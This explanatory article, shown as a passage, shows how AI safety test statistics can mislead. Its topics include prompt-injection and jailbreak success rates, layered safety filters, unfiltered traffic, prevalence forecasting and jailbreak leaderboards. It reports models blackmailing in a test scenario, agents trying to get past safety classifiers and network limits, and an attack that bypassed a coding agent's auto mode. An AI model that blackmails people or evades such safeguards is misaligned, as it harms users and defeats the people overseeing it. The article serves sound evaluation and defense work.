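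Critics of the blackmail study object that its scenario is too contrived to match any identifiable real situation. If they are right, multiplying the 96% rate by the frequency of such situations would be meaningless. Defenders reply that a model should not blackmail people even in a contrived situation, and that the test reveals a flaw worth fixing. Their reply justifies running the test, but a forecast would also require the frequency of similar situations in real use and evidence that the model would behave the same way in them.

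Readers can use a conditional rate safely only if testers state the condition next to it and give the number of eligible cases, the total number of cases and the rate over all cases. To compare two models, testers should also report results for the cases that are eligible for both, or create the condition in every run, as the institute did. If they designed a scenario to provoke misbehavior, they should say how many versions they tried and whether they kept revising it until a model failed. A scenario that testers revised against one model may be unusually hard for that model, as are attacks that testers chose because they had already worked against it.

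## Testing the model alone or with its safeguards

A rate also applies only to the system the testers ran, which may differ from the one people use. Testers can test the model alone, with filters around it, or as a finished product, which also has a system prompt, tools and a reasoning setting. Each combination is a configuration, and the same model can have very different rates in different configurations.

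Readers often have to search for whether a model was tested with its safeguards. At the start of its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that its tests include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, but it makes exceptions for much of the safety testing. For example, it tested the model's responses to harmful requests without the real-time probes and monitoring that it uses in production.

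### System prompts and reasoning settings

Anthropic gives those results both for the model alone, as developers reach it through the API, and for the model with the system prompt of the chat website. Subtracting the published harmless response rates from 100% gives the share of harmful requests on which each model failed:

| Model | Model alone | With the website's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% |
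| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

The website's configuration cut every model's failures by at least half, but it helped Sonnet 5 most, moving it from third place to first. Sonnet 5 also refused 1.54% of harmless requests on the website, about three times the rate of the other models, so some of its gain probably came from being more cautious in general.

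The system prompt may not explain the whole difference between the columns. For the model alone, Anthropic averaged Opus 5's results with and without thinking, whereas on the website Opus 5 always thinks before it answers. Readers can't apply a fixed correction for this, because the effect of thinking varies between tests. Thinking made Opus 4.8 harder to hijack in the coding test described earlier but easier to hijack in the browser test, where 31.5% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 17.8% without it.

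Developers sometimes test a version of a model that nobody outside the company will use. To learn whether Opus 5 could run a propaganda campaign, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training. That version's median score was 23.5 out of 32 on a simulated effort to discourage voting, while the fully trained version refused the task. Because the score measures ability and the refusal measures willingness, neither result can be used in place of the other.

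### Where filters act

An agent that browses the web takes in text from strangers and then acts, which gives a filter two places to intervene. In some of Anthropic's products, probes inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. For an injection to succeed, it has to get past the probes, persuade the model and then get past the classifier:

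success rate = share that pass the probes × share of those that the model obeys × share of the resulting actions that pass the classifier

If the probes miss 10% of injections, the model obeys 30% of those, and the classifier misses 10% of the resulting actions, then 0.3% of injections succeed. This calculation is valid only if each rate is measured on the attacks that got through the previous stage. Injections that look innocent enough to pass the probes may also tend to request innocent-looking actions. If the classifier misses half of those actions, 1.5% of injections succeed, five times as many. Anthropic designed the two layers to fail independently, but a tester has to measure them together to find out whether they do.

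Filters can also alert the model or reroute a request instead of blocking it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes classifiers that alert the model to a suspected injection and leave the response to the model. Other filters, such as those on Fable 5, pass the request to a weaker model. This kind of safeguard can raise the rate of bad behavior while reducing the expected harm. Opus 5, for example, falls back to Opus 4.8, and in Anthropic's behavioral tests the combined system scored slightly worse on some dimensions than Opus 5 alone because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. Anthropic believes the combination is still safer because Opus 4.8 can do less damage.

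### Rates with and without filters

Anthropic's system cards report several tests both ways. All the results below are for models with thinking:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded: no filters | With filters | Scenarios broken: no filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32.5% | 10% |
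| Opus 4.8, browsing | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |

Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the first three tests and ten in the last.

The most striking pair of rates, 31.5% without the filters and 0.5% with them, counts attempts. Anthropic divided the successful injections by those the model had viewed, because models take different routes through a website and may miss some. Counted by environment, attackers succeeded in 81 of 129 without the filters and 5 (3.9%) with them, a 16-fold reduction compared with about 63-fold for attempts. The 0.5% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who plants a single injection, while 3.9% applies if the attacker can try ten in the same environment.

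Filters usually reduce the rate per attempt by more than the rate per scenario, because they have to stop every successful attack on a scenario to protect it. If a filter stops a share s of the attacks that would have worked, independently each time, then for a scenario with m such attacks:

chance that the scenario is still broken = 1 − s^m

A filter that stops 70% of successful attacks leaves a scenario broken 30% of the time if one attack would have worked, 66% if three would have, and more than 99.9% if 24 would have. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 averaged about 24 successful attacks per broken scenario. The filters stopped 70% of those attacks, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 23 to 15 of 40. Opus 5 had three or four successful attacks per broken scenario. Its attack success rate and its share of scenarios broken fell by nearly the same proportion, and broken scenarios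 dropped from 13 to 4 of 40.

For Opus 4.8, even that fall is larger than random filtering would produce if every broken scenario had 24 successes. Either some scenarios had only a few successes, or the filters catch certain kinds of attack almost every time and others hardly ever. In the second case, the filters would help ordinary users but give less protection to the target of a patient attacker, who could look for the kinds that get through.

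The results for agents that operate a computer are mixed. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic tested three models with and without thinking, and in all six cases the filters reduced the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic made eight such comparisons on 14 scenarios. The share rose in five and stayed the same in three. For Sonnet 4.6 with thinking, the filters cut the success rate per attempt from 12.0% to 6.21%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from six to nine.

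Anthropic points out that the rise for Opus 4.8, from seven scenarios to eight, came from a single success in 200 attempts. Chance may explain the other increases too. Alternatively, the attacker may adapt by trying a wider variety of methods when a filter blocks its usual one, and occasionally find one that works. Either way, the later results give no evidence that these filters protect a computer-operating agent from someone who can try 200 times.

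### Rankings that change with the filters

Filters help some models more than others, so adding them can change which model has the lower failure rate. In the browser test without filters, Opus 4.8 failed on 31.5% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview on 5.9%. With filters, Opus 4.8 had the lower rate, at 0.5% against 2.4%. The order also reversed in the coding test. Without filters, Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of attempts and Opus 5 on 0.56%. Filters reduced the rate only to 0.41% for Mythos 5, but to 0.18% for Opus 5.

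One possible reason is that the probes are small detectors trained on a model's internal activity. A probe built for one model cannot be used unchanged on another, so "with safeguards" may refer to detectors of different quality in each row of a table.

The meaning of the phrase can also change while the model stays the same. Two months after publishing the 0.5% figure, Anthropic reported a filtered rate of 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in the browser test, this time with auto mode. The unfiltered rate was still 31.5%, but a reader who compared only the filtered rates might conclude that the model had become six times as robust.

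Developers can also loosen filters on purpose. For the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its browser filters with new ones that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production. With thinking turned off, attackers broke Opus 4.6 in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old filters and in three (0.77%) with the new ones. A difference of two scenarios would mean little alone, but the other two models tested also had two more broken scenarios each. Most users would probably accept this trade-off, but they can judge it only if the developer reports the attack success rate and the false alarms for the same version of the filters.

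A filtered rate may also be very low because the attackers were not trying to defeat the filters. Professional testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. If the testers worked against the model alone, they had no reason to disguise their injections from a probe. The cybersecurity tests of Opus 5 are more demanding because an automated attacker can adapt to the filters. It gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when a filter has blocked it, and can go back and try another route. Anthropic reports a very low success rate under these conditions.

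### Comparing a bare model with a filtered one

Suppose two companies' models each answer 10% of harmful requests, and each company adds a filter that stops four fifths of those answers. Both products then answer 2% of harmful requests. A tester who removes only the first company's filter will report 10% for its product and 2% for the other.

Anthropic's comparisons with its rivals have this imbalance, which works against Anthropic. It tested Claude models without safeguards on Gray Swan's benchmark, while its rivals' models may have had them. It did the same in a one-week contest in May 2026, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 and other models in 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced.

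Anthropic can switch off its own filters but not a competitor's, so it may be comparing a bare Claude model with a rival that has filters. The comparison is easy to defend when Claude resists more attacks, because adding its filters should only widen the lead. If Claude had come out behind, nobody could have told whether the model or the missing filters were responsible. Either way, the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, because the rival's result may include the effect of filters.

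Anthropic also calls the contest results a lower bound on the robustness of deployed systems, which is reasonable for systems that run the filters. Most of its own agentic products do so by default. Claude Cowork, the product used for the browser test, always runs at least the probes, so the 31.5% rate doesn't apply to any Cowork customer. But the later browser results cover only the model without safeguards and the model with auto mode. The rate for customers who use the probes without auto mode is somewhere between the two, which for Opus 5 with thinking means anywhere from 0% to 3.70%.

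A safety index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 has the opposite imbalance. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index tests proprietary models through their makers' own endpoints but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. The results therefore include any filters at a proprietary model's endpoint but leave out the filters that a careful company would add to an open model.

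Artificial Analysis wants to simulate a motivated wrongdoer, and the unequal treatment is accurate for that purpose. Someone who downloads a model can leave out its filters, while someone who uses a hosted model has to deal with whatever its provider runs. But for a hospital choosing a model to run behind its own filters, the index is biased against open models.

Testers can avoid the problem by listing each configuration as a separate system, as MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* does for two Mistral models. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B both earned the grade "Fair" through the plain API and "Good" with output moderation, a filter on what the model writes.

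*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should always publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. In its tests of older models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge of dangerous chemistry, answering 70% to 75% of questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Both results matter because the low compliance rate supports offering o1 through an API, while the high knowledge score shows what thieves would gain if they stole the model and trained away its refusals.

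Practice varies between companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) singled out OpenAI for assessing risks on models before mitigation. Outside testers may also receive a configuration that the public never gets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some outside testers work on pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, while generally released models have classifiers.

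### Traffic that the filters never check

Even a fair test of a filter covers only the requests that reach it. If the filter checks a share c of harmful requests and misses a share m of those, then:

share that gets through = (1 − c) + c × m

A filter that checks 98% of harmful requests and misses 5% of those it checks lets 6.9% of harmful requests through. A perfect filter with the same coverage would still let 2% through. The share of harmful requests that the filter checks, c, can be much lower than the share of all traffic it checks, because people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for ways to avoid the filter.

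Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Tests of the classifiers could not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers worked as measured wherever they ran.

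The blogger Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them instead of finding a jailbreak. Nearly all of the 133 million exchanges were probably harmless, however, so their number does not measure harm. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

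Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about what Sonnet 5 flagged but doesn't measure how much it missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. However, it now considers other similar gaps more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

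Measuring what a detector misses requires a list of harmful conversations from another source, and that list can also be incomplete. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

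The denominator of the 78% leaves out any harmful conversations the stronger classifier missed. Suppose the stronger classifier correctly flagged 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations. Self-assessment would have caught 624 of those 800 and between none and all of the other 200, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Since June 2026, self-assessment has in fact uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

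## From test results to rates in real use

Prevalence is the share of real messages, conversations or users in which a behavior occurs. Even a test that includes every filter does not measure it. Testers choose hard cases because they would learn little from ordinary requests, which rarely produce failures. Real traffic is mostly ordinary, so test rates are usually much higher than prevalence.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that its error rates do not represent average traffic because the company built the test sets around cases that its models were handling badly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that the auto mode classifier missed 7% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic cautions against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic.

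### Weighting by real traffic

To convert test results into a prevalence, testers can use the same weighted average as for categories of harm, with shares of real traffic as the weights:

prevalence = sum over request types of (share of traffic × failure rate for that type)

In an invented example, a chatbot receives a million messages of three types:

| Type of message | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
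|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 989,000 | 0.01% | 99 |
| Sensitive | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Written to provoke a failure | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 299 |

The chatbot fails on 0.03% of messages in real use. On a test set with 10% ordinary messages, 30% sensitive ones and 60% written to provoke a failure, it would fail on 6.3%, about 210 times the rate in real use.

An improvement can also change the two rates by different amounts. Suppose an update halves the failure rate on the provoking messages and changes nothing else. The test rate falls by almost half, to 3.3%, but the prevalence falls by only a sixth, because two thirds of the failures in real use came from other messages.

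OpenAI reported both kinds of improvement when it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) give these shares of responses that fell short of the company's standards:

| Subject | Test failures before | Test failures after | Reduction on the test | Reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
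| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, the model improved more on the test than in use. One likely reason is that OpenAI chose test cases its existing models got wrong, which lowered the old model's score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both a test rate and a forecast for real traffic. For the forecast, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and labeled the new replies automatically. Sol produced prohibited sexual content on 5.2% of the challenging test prompts, but was forecast to do so in only 0.07% of conversation turns. If both figures use the same criterion, prompts as difficult as those in the test can make up at most about 1.3% of turns, because a larger share would push the overall rate above 0.07%.

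The two methods showed changes in opposite directions. Sol failed slightly less often than GPT-5.5 on the challenging prompts (5.2% against 5.6%), but was forecast to fail 40% more often in real traffic (0.07% against 0.05%). Chance could explain either result. OpenAI calls the increase statistically significant, but it used a 10% threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change could still be labelled significant.

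### Users, messages and conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 post also estimated how many people show signs of a mental-health crisis while using ChatGPT. The Decoder converted the shares of users into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
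| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the last column does not add up to a total.

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one flagged message is enough to count a person for the whole week. For psychosis or mania, the two shares imply that an affected user sends roughly one flagged message for every seven messages an average user sends on any subject. For suicide, the criteria also differ, because OpenAI counted users only if their conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent, but counted messages with implicit signs too.

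The length of the period also matters. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would equal the weekly share of 0.07%. If different people did each week, the yearly share could reach 3.6%.

Critics focused on the absolute numbers. City AM's *ChatGPT* argued that the small percentages amount to millions of people who may face serious mental-health problems while talking to a chatbot. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, also cited the percentages alongside the figure of 800 million users. The criticism is partly fair, since anyone planning crisis support needs to know how many people may need it. But these numbers describe users' condition, and many people have such symptoms whether or not they use ChatGPT. Researchers would need a comparison group to estimate how many people ChatGPT harmed.

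The numbers also don't show how many bad replies ChatGPT gave, because OpenAI published only how much the failure rate in these conversations had fallen, not the rate itself.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages would give a prevalence of 0.01% even if nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that small changes in measurement can substantially change the results.

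*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, used conversations as the denominator. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

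In the sample, these rates correspond to fewer than 1,500 and about 5,000 conversations, respectively. Sharma and colleagues do not convert the rates into numbers of people, though they note that even low rates produce meaningful numbers at the scale of AI use. They measured potential because they usually could not see what users went on to believe or do.

A rate of one in 1,000 conversations is close to 0.07% of weekly users (about one in 1,400), but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies looked for different things and used different denominators. Someone who has 50 conversations in a week could be counted up to 50 times in the first rate but only once in the second.

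Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured this trend only in conversations that users had given feedback on, so a change in who gives feedback could produce the same trend. The researchers leave the cause open.

A similar problem affects Anthropic's comparison of two ways to run Claude Code. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't convert these figures to shares of all sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the shares of all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, making auto mode slightly worse.

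Rates for agents can use an even smaller unit, such as the completion, which is one output from the model. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, along with some test runs, and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A long task can require hundreds of completions. If every task took 200, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 2% of tasks included such an attempt.

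### What zero failures can rule out

Some tests record no failures. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments when auto mode was on. The Decoder reported this in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and noted that the result depends on auto mode.

A zero is compatible with a range of true rates. For n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures drops to 5%:

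(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 129 environments, the upper bound is 2.3%, so attackers might succeed within ten attempts in about one of every 43 similar environments. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 environments without a failure.

Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, 1,290 in total. Attempts in the same environment are not independent, so dividing 3 by 1,290 would give a misleading bound of 0.23%. In the computer-use test, one scenario accounted for every success against Opus 5 with thinking. Without that scenario, the bound would have been 0.12%, less than a quarter of the measured 0.54%.

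The same issue arises with the 0.00% that Anthropic published for Claude Code in August 2026. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. How many independent trials this is worth depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of attempts at the same scenario:

effective trials = 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

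| Correlation (ρ) | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

When every attempt fails, testers cannot estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count 72 trials and accept a bound of about 4%.

The zero is mostly evidence about the models themselves. In the same test, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. If that average covers the three Claude models in the test, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The attacks could work, since 5.83% of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of OpenAI's coding agent.

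These bounds apply only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported success rates of 60% to 80% with an attack written for Opus 5 in auto mode. The sample was small. Three successes in five runs, for example, would give 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the bound from the earlier test.

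Both results can be correct because they have different denominators. Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 scenarios, while Rehberger repeated one attack that already worked. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario, and it had succeeded seven times in ten, the published rate would have been about 1% of attempts. Readers would not have known from that average that one attack usually succeeded.

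The attack may also belong to a different category. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. If so, testing more prompt injection scenarios would not have produced a bound that covered it. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security.

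In a public challenge earlier in the year, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an AI assistant to reveal secrets by email, and every attempt failed. People are a better denominator here than emails, because one person's attempts probably resemble each other. If the participants were a random sample, at most about 0.15% of similar people would succeed. But the challenge tested only one assistant with one set of instructions, and an expert with a better method is not a random draw from the same group. Willison wrote that the failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

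### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/n rule counts only passes and failures, so it gives the same result for two models that both pass 1,000 trials, even if one came close to failing several times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures among far more queries than anyone has tested.

They start with a sample of queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 has a probability of about 0.1%, although one trial would almost certainly record a pass. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extend the trend among them to larger numbers:

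−log Q(n) ≈ A × n^(−c)

Only one query in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher, and the constants A and c come from the ten queries. The formula resembles the power law for repeated attempts at a goal, but here n counts different queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The left side of the formula then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n. If the trend continues, one query in 100,000 will produce the behavior at least 1.7% of the time, and one in a million will produce it at least 6.5% of the time.

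The same curve helps to forecast the chance that at least one response fails across all the queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of queries, as it does with repeated attempts at one goal. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72%.

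The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error was less than two percentage points, so the largest relative errors must mostly involve tiny probabilities. A forecast of one in a billion when the true rate is one in a trillion is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but would rarely change a decision.

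Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the sampled queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases.

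The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. One is that the ten highest probabilities in the sample already follow the trend of the rarer, more dangerous queries. This may not hold if the sample is small or unlucky. The other is that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Attackers violate this second assumption when they change their queries in response to the model, and ordinary users may violate it when they find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled, but popular models receive billions of queries a day.

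OpenAI's later *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) starts from real traffic instead of queries written by a model. It describes the replay method behind the GPT-5.6 forecasts and tests it on about 1.3 million conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 unwanted behaviors, then later compared them with real use. Across several models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were around a factor of ten. When a behavior became much more or less common after a release, replay predicted the direction and the new rate better than tests with challenging prompts did.

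Replay also makes models less likely to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones, but it recognized traditional tests almost every time. Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private traffic, so the company also tried the method on 100,000 public WildChat conversations. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, but were still accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

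The method cannot measure behaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing their samples from past usage, which would let developers use replayed traffic to study rarer failures too. This approach would still miss attackers who adapt to the new model, because their queries are not in the old conversations.

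## How these choices change model rankings and policy conclusions

Governments and companies choosing between AI systems rarely see the traffic data behind such forecasts and rely mostly on public rankings and headline percentages. In 2026 two organizations published safety rankings with very different denominators. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ranks models by how much it costs to find a reliable way to break them. Artificial Analysis ranks them by how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

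### The cost of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind FAR.AI's July ranking. The researchers combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. An experienced tester chose 500 of the combinations, and the other 1,000 were random. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak in a field if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

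FAR.AI's headline cost is the money it spent running the random attacks on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The denominator is therefore a count of successful attacks. Timm and colleagues also give enough data to compare the models in other ways:

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per universal jailbreak | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
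| Universal in at least one field, of 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal in at least one field, of 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal in biology, of 1,000 random attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests answered without an attack within ten attempts, of 360 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fable 5 and Sol do at least as well as the other two models in every row, so the broad ranking holds for these attacks. The size of the gap between Grok and Gemini depends more on the measure. Gemini looks 4.8 times as hard to break as Grok by cost, 3.5 times by the number of random attacks that worked, and 1.7 times by the number of expert attacks. Without an attack, Gemini did as well as Sol.

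The cost of breaking a model also depends on what its developer charges for the API. If a developer doubled its prices, its model would appear twice as hard to break.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest field, at $24 per universal jailbreak. But Timm and colleagues calculate a second cost that includes confirming that an attack is reliable and gives less credit for near-copies of the same attack. By that measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest, at $102. Gemini's costs range from $307 to $581, so the announcement's statement that it breaks "for under $300" no longer holds.

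The announcement also states that $58 was enough to build an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every field. But $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one field, and none of the random attacks was universal in biology.

For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,200 on the attacker's cost, more than 200 times Grok's $58. The bound is the same for both models and in every field, so it seems to reflect how many attacks FAR.AI tried rather than a difference in the models' strength. The ratio falls to about 15 to 20 if the attacker fully tests every attack instead of first screening out the weak ones on a few requests, because attacking Grok then costs $719 to $954 per field. Timm and colleagues varied many such assumptions and found that the models stayed in the same order.

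The 75% threshold may have excluded some universal jailbreaks. In a comparison with human labels, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of successful responses and wrongly counted 2.3% of the others as successful. An attack that worked on every request would therefore score about 76% on average, barely above the threshold. If the judge's misses were independent, such an attack would score below 75% about a third of the time.

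In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a perfect attack would usually not count as universal. This may partly explain why no random attack was universal there, though the judge may make fewer mistakes on very strong attacks. An attack can still qualify, since ten expert attacks were universal in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3.

Counting universal jailbreaks also leaves out failures spread across many attacks that each work only occasionally. Suppose each of the 1,500 attacks works on 10% of requests to model G, while against model H, 100 attacks work on 80% of requests and the other 1,400 never work. G then fails on 10% of attempts and H on 5.3%, but G has no universal jailbreaks and H has 100. H is the greater worry if attackers share reusable prompts, and G is if they each try their own.

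Gray Swan ranks safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by the chance that a single attempt to bypass them works. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of attempts in chemistry and 2.9% in biology, and Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7% and 6.2%. By this measure, both models were slightly weaker in biology. However, FAR.AI's random attacks found universal jailbreaks in every field tested except biology. The two evaluations also used different models and attacks, so the choice between counting successful attempts and counting universal jailbreaks may explain only part of the contrast.

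### Weighing refusals against helpful answers

FAR.AI's ranking would give a perfect result to a model that refused everything. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1 avoids this by combining two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests about the same kinds of harm that it answers. It gives refusals more weight. If w is the weight on refusals, an ordinary weighted average is:

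score = w × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − w) × answer rate on harmless requests

The choice of w can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model J refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model K refuses 93% and answers 95%.

| Weight on refusals | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.5 | 94.0 |
| 75% | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| 90% | 96.1 | 93.2 |

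J overtakes K when the weight passes about 81%. With a harmonic mean, which penalizes a low score on either part more heavily, the threshold rises to about 85%.

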